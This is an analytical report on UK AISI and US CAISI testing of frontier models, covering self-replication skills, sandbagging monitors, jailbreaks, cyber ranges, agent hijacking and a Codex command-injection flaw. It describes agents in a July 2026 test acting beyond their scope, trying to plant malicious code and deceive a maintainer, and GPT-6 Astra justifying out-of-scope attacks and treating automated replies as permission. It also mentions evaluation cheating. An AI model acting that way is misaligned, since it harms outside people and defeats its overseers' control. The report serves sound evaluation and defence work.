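To test autonomy, AISI gives agents software tasks and groups them by how long a human expert would need. On tasks that take a person at least an hour, the best models' success rate rose from less than 5% in late 2023 to more than 40% by mid-2025.

The RepliBench benchmark tests the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. The model might have to buy computing power from a cloud provider or pass a financial service's identity checks. AISI reports results for 11 of RepliBench's 20 evaluations. On these, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. They were best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at copying themselves onto new machines and staying there.

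These tasks are simplified versions of the real actions, and a model would have to complete several of them in sequence without anyone noticing. If it had a 60% chance at each of four independent stages, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. The rise from 5% to 60% shows a large improvement in the separate skills, but the chance of completing the whole sequence is much lower than 60%.

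AISI also looks for sandbagging. It used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of past tests for models that reasoned openly about holding back. The monitor found none, though in a few cases a model noticed it was being tested and acted differently. AISI acknowledges that a model could sandbag in ways this kind of monitor can't detect.

### Safeguards

AISI's staff test safeguards by acting as attackers and trying to get answers that the developer's policies forbid. They look particularly for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many harmful requests. They mainly measure how long an expert needs to find one.

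By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, but the effort required varied widely. For biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to break one model and more than seven hours to break another released six months later. A single system was often much better defended on biology than on other subjects. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097), so more capable models were not reliably harder to break.

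In February 2026, AISI published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Expert hours are a useful measure as long as attackers have to work by hand, but once somebody has automated an attack, the seven hours it first took an expert are a poor guide to what the next attacker will need.

Of AISI's regular tests, these come closest to testing the product that customers use. A developer's defences can include a separate model that monitors the conversation and blocks dangerous outputs, so an attacker has to defeat the whole service. The test doesn't have to include programs on the customer's own machine, such as a coding agent's harness.

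### Human influence

AISI measures persuasion by asking people for their views on a political issue before and after they talk to a model. The score is the average change, in percentage points, compared with a control group. Larger models were more persuasive, but further training aimed at persuasion had a larger effect than size. The techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

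Persuasion in an experiment doesn't necessarily mean that people end up misinformed. AISI compared people who researched political issues with a chatbot and people who searched the internet themselves. Both groups came to believe more accurate information and less misinformation, and the changes were almost exactly the same size in each group. These results may differ from those of persuasion experiments because people looking something up aren't talking to a model that is arguing for a position.

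In June 2026, AISI introduced RealityTest, a benchmark that tests whether AI systems disclose their identity when users ask. It covers text and speech in five languages.

### Short cyber tasks

AISI has two main kinds of cyber test. The first is a suite of short, self-contained tasks in the style of capture-the-flag competitions, where a player exploits a weakness in a system to find hidden text. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the suite has 95 tasks at four levels of difficulty. At the expert level, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%. According to Digital Today, GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds on a reverse-engineering task, which required it to work out how a program functions without seeing the source code. A human expert might need about 12 hours.

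To follow progress, AISI estimates a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, uses 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. If horizons double every *d* months, they grow in a year by a factor of

2^(12/*d*).

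AISI's estimate of the doubling time, *d*, fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, which raises the implied growth from about 2.8 times a year to about 5.9 times. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trends from both estimates.

It is hard to tell by how much, because the suite is running out of difficult tasks. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so it can compare new models with old ones. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

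### The Last Ones

The second kind of cyber test is the cyber range, a simulated network. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that capture-the-flag tasks were too simple and unrealistic for advanced systems and represented defensive monitoring poorly, so AISI began building its own ranges.

The best known, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company. The agent starts with access to the network and has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as a chain of 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. The agent has to map the network, exploit weaknesses, steal passwords and other credentials, move from machine to machine, work out how unfamiliar software works and establish further access.

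In the range, one step toward the database is to compromise the simulated company's build pipeline. Intruders had this kind of access at SolarWinds.

AISI counts how many of the attack's 32 steps an agent completes and how many attempts reach the end. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32. AISI reported in May that a newer version of it succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10. These results don't establish which model is better, because with only ten attempts each, the standard 95% intervals are wide and overlap: about 31% to 83% for the newer Mythos Preview and 11% to 60% for GPT-5.5.

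The scores may understate the models' ability. Agents were limited to 100 million tokens per attempt, and AISI thinks they would probably get further with more. But the simulated company is an easy target, because nobody is watching for intruders and the agent isn't penalized for setting off an alert.

Completing the range is evidence of supply-chain capability. The build pipeline belongs to a fictional company, so Mythos Preview's score of 6 out of 10 does not depend on how secure Anthropic's own release process is.

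### Zero Energy

Since April, AISI has built harder ranges. For Zero Energy, the designers tried to build a secure network and left the agent to find its own way in, rather than planting a route to the goal as they did in The Last Ones. The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and the agent has to recover an administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password that an attacker can reuse. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design.

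Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months on the test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Two OpenAI models did. The table shows the completed attacks on AISI's ranges, including Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system.

| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
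| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

An infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. A typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them and built tools of their own, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

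The perfect scores come with caveats. AISI had meant the models to find their own way into internal systems, but a misconfigured router gave them access, although they still had no login credentials. AISI had also turned off a Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation. The network's machines had automated protection, but there was no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack. According to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI plans a version with two starting positions, one inside the network and one outside. That would allow AISI to measure the ability to break in separately from the ability to move around afterwards.

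AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the results do not reflect how the models perform in public deployment, where the safeguards are on. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports OpenAI's response that AISI tested a pre-release version and that the released model has stricter safeguards. Both points are fair, but AISI did not repeat the attack with the safeguards on, so the test does not measure how much they reduce the risk.

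Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. A model that can't get past a good security team may still break into an organisation without one.

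### The incident of July 2026

In July 2026, agents in one of AISI's cyber tests took action against real people and organisations. AISI had been comparing a new cyber range with an existing one in 122 runs of seven models. It had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and left the agents connected to the internet so that they could download tools.

On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and to deceive its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert and has found no evidence of harm to anyone outside.

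Mythos 5 acted outside its limits in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%, and Sol in 1 of 35, or about 3%. These percentages are not reliable as general rates. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and the runs were not independent, because some later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. But nobody had told any of the agents to deceive people or attack outside software, so the incident is evidence of a propensity for supply-chain attacks, which The Last Ones does not measure.

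The agents were trying to solve their assigned task, which AISI had made harder than it intended. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the permitted scope. The prompt can't fully explain this, because some agents went beyond it even when they had everything they needed. AISI can't say with confidence when the agents understood that their targets were real.

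The internet connection was deliberate, so no agent broke out of its sandbox. AISI had accepted the risk of connecting weaker models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. There had been other warnings, including cheating in all of AISI's cyber capability evaluations, which it had reported a week before the discovery.

AISI has since changed how it designs tests. Staff could previously grant internet access by default, but must now justify it for each evaluation. AISI is building finer network controls into its ranges and introducing monitoring that can block an action during a test. It is also adding checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. These should improve the results as well as security, because a score on an impossible task mostly measures what an agent does when it runs out of legitimate options. AISI ran Zero Energy later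 in the year without internet access.

### GPT-6 Astra and the simulated supply chain

An offline simulation lets AISI study the same behaviour without putting anyone at risk. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, AISI switched off the cyber classifiers and gave the model a security test in an environment with a simulated internet. The task had a defined scope, but the model could also reach simulated software outside that scope.

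GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on software outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. If AISI gave each model the same number of runs, the smallest number that fits these percentages is 48, with 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol. The 95% confidence intervals would then be roughly 18% to 43% for Astra and 2% to 17% for Sol, which would be good evidence of an increase but too wide to establish exact rates. GPT-5.5's true rate could still be several per cent, even with no attacks in 48 runs.

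The figures combine two things. To complete an attack, a model has to attempt one and be able to carry it out:

P(complete) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt).

GPT-5.5's completion rate of zero could mean that it never tried or that it tried and failed. AISI found that Astra engaged in a range of unsanctioned attack activities more often than the two older models, which suggests that it was more inclined to attack as well as more skilled. A separate count of attempts would better measure propensity, while the completion rate better reflects how much damage a model would do if nothing stopped it.

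AISI then rewrote the instructions to make clear that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still completed attacks on simulated internet targets, but only occasionally. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that the model sometimes justified an attack on the grounds that it was harmless or that nobody had forbidden it.

Astra also often asked for permission, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A person might have refused permission and prevented some of the attacks, so the test may overstate the risk for a supervised agent. But many people let agents work unattended so that they don't have to answer such questions.

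AISI considers simulation awareness, a form of evaluation awareness, the main limitation, and it could bias the results in either direction. Based on the transcripts and earlier incidents, AISI thinks it is "possible the model could attempt this unsanctioned behaviour" outside a simulation. The evidence probably can't support a stronger claim.

OpenAI reported a more favourable result from its own tests, in which GPT-6 Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings can be true, because a model can break fewer rules on average and still do worse in a particular situation, especially a difficult hacking task with tempting targets nearby. The average alone would not show this, which is a good reason to have an outside group choose some of the tests.

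AISI notes that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour, so the 29.2% is not an estimate for the public product. It thinks sandboxing and monitoring may also be necessary, although both could become less reliable as models improve. Experience from earlier incidents helps in assessing a new model, but AISI calls detecting failures that no previous model has shown an urgent and open problem.

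### The software that AISI examines

None of the test domains in the Trends Report covers how a developer builds, signs, publishes or updates its software. But AISI's Control Red Team does test some of the software around models, by attacking the monitors that AI companies use internally to watch their own agents. AISI published early lessons from this work in July 2026. The work is somewhat relevant to software delivery because a weak monitor could allow an agent to tamper with a company's code, but it tests only one of the protections around the build environment.

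For the Trends Report, AISI also studied the tools that people connect to agents, sorting more than 1,000 public finance tools into five levels by how much autonomy they gave an AI system. New tools increasingly allowed agents to make transactions as well as read data. AISI worked from public listings and did not check whether the tools did what their publishers claimed, so the study shows the permissions on offer, but not how the software behaves after installation.

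Government bodies can test more of a product when they work with its developer. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes end-to-end security testing with these bodies, including the US centre's work on ChatGPT agent.

AISI came closest to testing a delivery system when its engineers used frontier models to look for security mistakes in the cloud platform that runs its own research. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, published in July 2026, describes the exercise. The same method could in principle find weaknesses in the machines that build and publish a coding agent, but AISI would need the developer to give it access.

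## What the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US government. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. In autumn 2026 the government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, but the model reports discussed here all use the older name.

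According to its NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre runs unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that could threaten national security, such as those relevant to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign AI systems, how widely people use them, and whether they might contain backdoors (hidden features that let an outsider control or misuse a system).

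CAISI depends on voluntary agreements to test American models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic have had such agreements since 2024. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), the two older agreements had been renegotiated to match the commerce secretary's directives and President Trump's AI action plan.

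That plan also directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. CAISI's main public reports since 2025 are therefore about Chinese models, with American ones included for comparison, and they contain little about what the centre finds when it tests an American model before release.

### What the reports cover

Four of these reports examine models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi) and Z.ai (which makes GLM). The table shows which areas have published results.

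| Area | DeepSeek, September 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Software engineering | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Science | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mathematics | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Safeguards | Yes | No | Yes | Only during cyber tests |
| Agent hijacking | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Censorship | Yes | Yes | No | No |
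| Cost | Yes | No | No | No |
| Adoption | Yes | Yes | No | No |

CAISI's DeepSeek results are now mainly of historical interest. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than leading US models to follow planted malicious instructions. With a common jailbreak, the same model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

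CAISI also found that one US model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, and that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models. Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the report made clear that "American AI dominates". A government promoting that message has an interest in the results. They may still be sound, but it matters whether CAISI tested the US and DeepSeek models in comparable configurations.

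NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found the model only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1. It also tested for censorship by measuring the share of Chinese Communist Party talking points that the model's answers agreed with. This share was about 26% when CAISI asked in Chinese but 7% in English, so testing only in English would have missed most of the problem.

CAISI evaluated another DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, in April 2026. The model was about eight months behind the leading US models overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

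### GLM-5.2's abilities

The newest report to cover several areas is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 as an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its weights. CAISI judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. The table gives percentage scores for GLM-5.2 and three US models.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
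|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (cyber) | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (cyber) | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| PortBench (software) | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 75.3 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74.5 | 83.0 | 79.5 | 79.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91.4 | 92.9 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 98.6 | 99.5 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
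| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 95.5 | 97.7 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 97.8 | 95.0 | 95.7 | 98.7 |

The mathematics tests no longer distinguish between these models, because all of them score at least 95%. ExploitBench is much harder. It gives a model a version of V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser, with a known flaw, along with the patch that fixes it. The model tries to build the most powerful attack it can. The test covers 41 flaws and has 16 levels of success for each, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker likes.

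The two software tests show why a government might want tests of its own. SWE-Bench Verified uses public problems from well-known projects, so a developer may have trained its model on them. PortBench is private. The model has to rewrite a command-line tool in another programming language, and hidden tests score the result. GLM-5.2 is 12 percentage points behind Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Verified but 19 behind on PortBench. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2 was roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

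To combine the results, CAISI uses item response theory, a method from human examinations. It gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and estimates both from the pattern of successes. The probability that the model solves the task is

*p*ᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

In CAISI's charts, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points above it has odds of 10 to 1, or about a 91% chance. On this scale, GLM-5.2 scored similarly to GPT-5.2, which was released about six months earlier. Its cyber ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was released about four months earlier.

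The formula assumes that the same tasks are hard for every model. A model trained intensively in one kind of hacking could break that assumption, and its overall score would then depend heavily on which tasks CAISI chose.

### GLM-5.2's safeguards

CAISI tested refusals with 30 cyber requests that each had a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. It sent the requests plainly and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on each model. GLM-5.2 refused most of them either way. But it refused none of the 10 ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, even over as many as 300 messages. Those tasks involve building real attacks but have no openly malicious purpose.

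The two results are compatible. GLM-5.2 seems to respond to the stated purpose of a request more than to the work involved, and a criminal can leave the purpose out. The refusal score alone would have made the model look much safer than it is.

GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the US models in the comparison. The test measures compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a detailed wrong answer scores as badly as an equally detailed correct one. The result therefore doesn't show whether the model's answers would be useful to someone building a weapon.

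### Kimi K3 and the reports since

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. A week later, the US and UK institutes published a joint assessment, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), and they updated it in August. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, but it never reached the most serious outcome, which is running arbitrary code on the target. The strongest models reached that outcome on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

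In The Last Ones, a simulated company network built by AISI, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the leading US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. This shows that it can finish the attack, but its success rate remains very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3% to 45%.

That single success still matters because it was a supply-chain attack, which included compromising the simulated company's build and release pipeline. TechInformed reports that Moonshot has since published Kimi K3's weights, so anyone with enough computing power can now run the model without a developer monitoring how they use it. As in AISI's earlier tests, though, the network was an easy target that nobody was defending.

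The institutes describe their work as "preliminary evaluations on a small set of public and private benchmarks". Kimi K3's overall cyber rating comes from ExploitBench alone, while the other models' ratings draw on more kinds of task. The assessment gives GLM-5.2 24% on ExploitBench, while CAISI's earlier report gave it 21.4%, with a margin of 0.9 points. NIST doesn't explain the difference. A change of harness or settings could account for it, so gaps of two or three points between reports may not reflect a difference in ability.

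As of mid-November 2026, NIST listed no newer model evaluation among its updates. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Congress began asking why in August. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Former officials also told the news agency that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear this could lead the centre to soften or withhold findings, while others think it could bring more influence and money.

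The centre still publishes some guidance. In October, it and two US security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited public comment on a draft guide to measuring how much a model helps its user.

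The centre also worked with Scale AI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the best of roughly 30 models answered about 67% of the questions correctly. Models usually answered even when they identified that a question might be dangerous.

These documents and tools could improve future tests, but they don't replace reports on particular models. The wider rules are also hard to examine. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

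### How an agent-hijacking test works

Agent hijacking is the closest of CAISI's measurements to what can go wrong on a user's computer. Hijacking is possible because a model receives its developer's instructions in the same input as outside material, such as emails and web pages, with no firm boundary between them.

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, explains how to test for hijacking. It uses AgentDojo, an open-source framework from researchers at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university. AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging app Slack and a bank, and gives the agent tools to use in each. A test might go as follows:

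1. The tester gives the agent an ordinary user task, such as summarising today's emails.
2. The tester plants instructions in one of the emails, telling the agent to download a program from an unknown address and run it.
3. The agent starts the user's task and reads the planted instructions along the way.
4. The tester checks whether the agent achieved the attacker's goal. If it ran the program, the scenario counts as a successful hijacking.

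The result is an attack success rate:

attack success rate = hijacked scenarios / all scenarios.

CAISI ran these tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so the numbers do not describe current products, but the lessons about method are less dated. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and its British counterpart then developed new attacks for this model on some of the office tasks and tried them on other tasks they had set aside, where the success rate rose to 81%. The model had not changed, so the first score had mostly measured its resistance to known attacks.

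Repeating an attack also makes it more likely to succeed. CAISI's attempts at five harmful goals succeeded 57% of the time on average, and the average rose to 80% when it tried each attack 25 times. If every attack had a 57% chance on each independent attempt, nearly all would work at least once in 25 tries. Even with a 5% chance, about 72% would. The remaining failures therefore suggest that some attacks have very little chance of working however often an attacker repeats them, while others will work if repeated enough.

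An average also gives every hijacking equal weight. One of the five attack goals CAISI tested was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and another was to steal a user's files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. A product with a low average could still be dangerous if its few failures are like the second. Sayash Kapoor, who studies agent evaluations, pointed out to the Associated Press that scoring only the final result can hide other problems. An agent may complete its task correctly but make a serious mistake along the way.

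CAISI itself added the goal of downloading and running a program, using a Linux container to represent the user's computer. This test comes close to measuring installation exposure, but the score depends only on whether the agent runs the program, not on what the sandbox and other protections would then allow the program to do.

For GLM-5.2, CAISI used a newer private test called HijackEval, which has simulated emails, calendar events and documents. For each model, goal and type of document, CAISI chose the most effective of 31 public attacks, then measured it on separate scenarios. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. An automated system that searches for new attacks was more successful. GLM-5.2 resisted more of that system's attempts than other open-weight models did, but fewer than the US models did, although CAISI ran this part with only one goal and one place to hide the instructions.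 The zero for public attacks is therefore a poor guide to how GLM-5.2 would hold up against a determined attacker, as the 11% was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### A competition to hijack 13 models

People can sometimes find attacks that an automated search misses. Gray Swan, an AI security company, held a public competition in which more than 400 participants tried to hijack 13 frontier models. Some models worked as coding agents, and others operated a computer or called software tools. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports more than 250,000 attempts and at least one successful attack on every model.

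That headline result is less alarming than it sounds, because a single successful attempt was enough for a model to count as beaten, and attempts averaged more than 19,000 per model. It still shows that these models are not immune, and an attacker who can place the same text in thousands of web pages or packages may need only a very low success rate.

Some models were much easier to hijack than others, and more capable models were not consistently more resistant. A company choosing a model for a coding agent therefore can't judge the model's security from its coding scores.

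Some families of attack also worked across many models and situations. Those that beat the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. An attacker could therefore develop planted instructions against a resistant model and expect them to work on several others. Testers can use the same kind of attack as a quick first check on each new model, as long as they then look for attacks designed for it.

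### Testing the weights or the service

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran it on its own cloud servers. It did not test the model through Z.ai's API, the interface that lets other programs use the model Z.ai hosts, or through any other company's hosting service. CAISI says that testing those services could give different results, "especially for security and safeguards evaluations".

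A downloaded model stays the same, so other researchers can repeat the test, and the developer can't see the questions or change the model partway through. But the government needs somewhere to run such models, and MeriTalk's *NIST seeks industry to host AI models for national security reviews* describes NIST's search for companies that could host them.

The results apply most directly to organisations that run GLM-5.2 on their own machines. They are a weaker guide to Z.ai's website and app, where Z.ai may filter requests, add its own system prompt or serve a slightly different version of the model. The app may also have ordinary security flaws. The GLM-5.2 report has no section on backdoors, although looking for them is part of the centre's job. Testing the weights might uncover a hidden trigger trained into the model, but it can't find a backdoor in Z.ai's app.

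The choice also affects the comparison with US models. For the security and safeguard tests, CAISI used the public configurations of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, including the developers' filters. It added no such filters to GLM-5.2, because someone who downloads the model would not have them by default. If two models each answer 40% of harmful requests, but a filter blocks three quarters of those answers from one model, the measured rates would be 40% for the unfiltered model and 10% for the filtered one. The filters may therefore explain some of the gap between GLM-5.2 and the US models.

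Whether this is unfair depends on the risk. A criminal can download GLM-5.2 to avoid any filter Z.ai uses, and can even alter the weights to remove the refusals. CAISI left the refusals in place, so its test probably understates how easily a criminal could misuse the model. But a customer worried about hijacking is buying the vendor's protections along with the model, so a test without them could make the service look worse than it is.

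The assessment of Kimi K3 came out before the planned release of the model's weights, and the institutes "ran a selective set of cyber evaluations" because of how the model was hosted, which NIST doesn't describe. The limited access at least partly explains why there are no published results for Kimi K3 on science, mathematics or agent hijacking.

### The flaws in ChatGPT agent

In July 2025, CAISI worked with OpenAI to test the security of a complete product, ChatGPT agent, which can use websites and computer systems on a person's behalf. OpenAI gave the testers early access, which helped them understand how the product worked, and they later attacked the released version.

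They found two previously unknown flaws of the kind conventional security testers look for in any software. Under certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to take control of the computer systems the agent could reach during a session, and to impersonate the user on other websites they had logged in to.

According to OpenAI, CAISI first thought that the two software flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections in the product stood in the way. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes this belief to OpenAI's engineers instead. The testers then got past those protections by combining the flaws with a hijack of the agent, in an attack that worked about half the time. They used ChatGPT agent to help find the flaws. CAISI reported the problem immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

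NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that the centre, working with the UK institute, found security issues in the companies' systems, but it refers readers to the companies' posts for details. The success rate and the speed of the repair are therefore OpenAI's own claims, though OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate how often the attack worked.

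Each half of the attack would have looked less serious alone. A standard hijacking test would have shown that the agent sometimes obeys planted instructions, but not that this could give an attacker control of a session. A conventional security review might have found the two flaws and rated them low priority. CAISI needed a working product to test and people with expertise in both agent hijacking and conventional security.

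From May to August 2025, the British testers also attacked the protections against biological misuse in ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some problems were in how OpenAI had configured its products rather than in the model itself, and allowed harmful material to pass in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased safeguards, let them read the reasoning of its safety monitors and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Real attackers would have none of these advantages, so some of the failures would have been much harder for them to find.

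Anthropic also gave both governments access to Claude and to the filters that protect it, and the testers found several prompt injection attacks and a new universal jailbreak. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic considered the jailbreak serious enough to restructure its safeguards instead of patching them.

In these cases, government testers went beyond the model, found ordinary software flaws in a commercial AI product and got them fixed. But OpenAI had invited them and described CAISI's part as a preliminary step. None of CAISI's model reports since then includes a comparable test of a vendor's product.

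The work also concerned a hosted product in use, not how OpenAI delivers software to customers. OpenAI could probably fix ChatGPT agent so quickly because it controls the service. A flaw in a program that people install, such as Codex CLI, would remain on their machines until they received an update. Neither OpenAI's account nor NIST's mentions any test of how the company builds or distributes such programs.

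## Four software incidents of spring 2026

Between late March and mid-May 2026, four failures in the software around AI models became public, affecting OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral. None began with a model misbehaving. VentureBeat (2026), a technology news site, grouped them together and argued that they exposed a gap no safety evaluation had covered. Whether that is right depends on what broke in each case, and the companies' accounts differ from VentureBeat's on several details.

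### The Codex branch name

When a user gives OpenAI's Codex a task through ChatGPT, the agent works with a copy of the user's GitHub code in a container, a walled-off environment on a server. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026) explains that these containers log in to GitHub with short-lived access tokens. Until a token expires, whoever holds it can do whatever the user allowed Codex to do on GitHub.

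A GitHub project can have several branches, which are parallel versions of its code, each with its own name. Codex put the branch name directly into a command for the shell, the program that runs typed commands. Some characters have a special meaning in a shell. A semicolon, for example, ends one command and starts another, so the container would run any command that someone had hidden after a semicolon in a branch name.

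Tyler Jespersen of Phantom Labs, the research arm of the security company BeyondTrust, found the flaw. According to VentureBeat, he could extract the user's GitHub token from the container in readable form. His team also used Unicode characters to make a malicious branch name look exactly like "main", the usual name for a project's primary branch. On a shared project, one such branch could have exposed many people's tokens.

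The flaw affected the ChatGPT website, Codex CLI, the Codex developer kit and the extension for code editors. OpenAI rated it critical and had fully fixed it by February, before BeyondTrust disclosed it on 30 March. TechRadar's *'Not just development tools'* lists the changes: stronger input checks, tighter control of tokens, and escaping, which makes the shell treat special characters as plain text. VentureBeat counts this case among three "adversary-driven" attacks, but it describes no one using the flaw except the researchers who found it.

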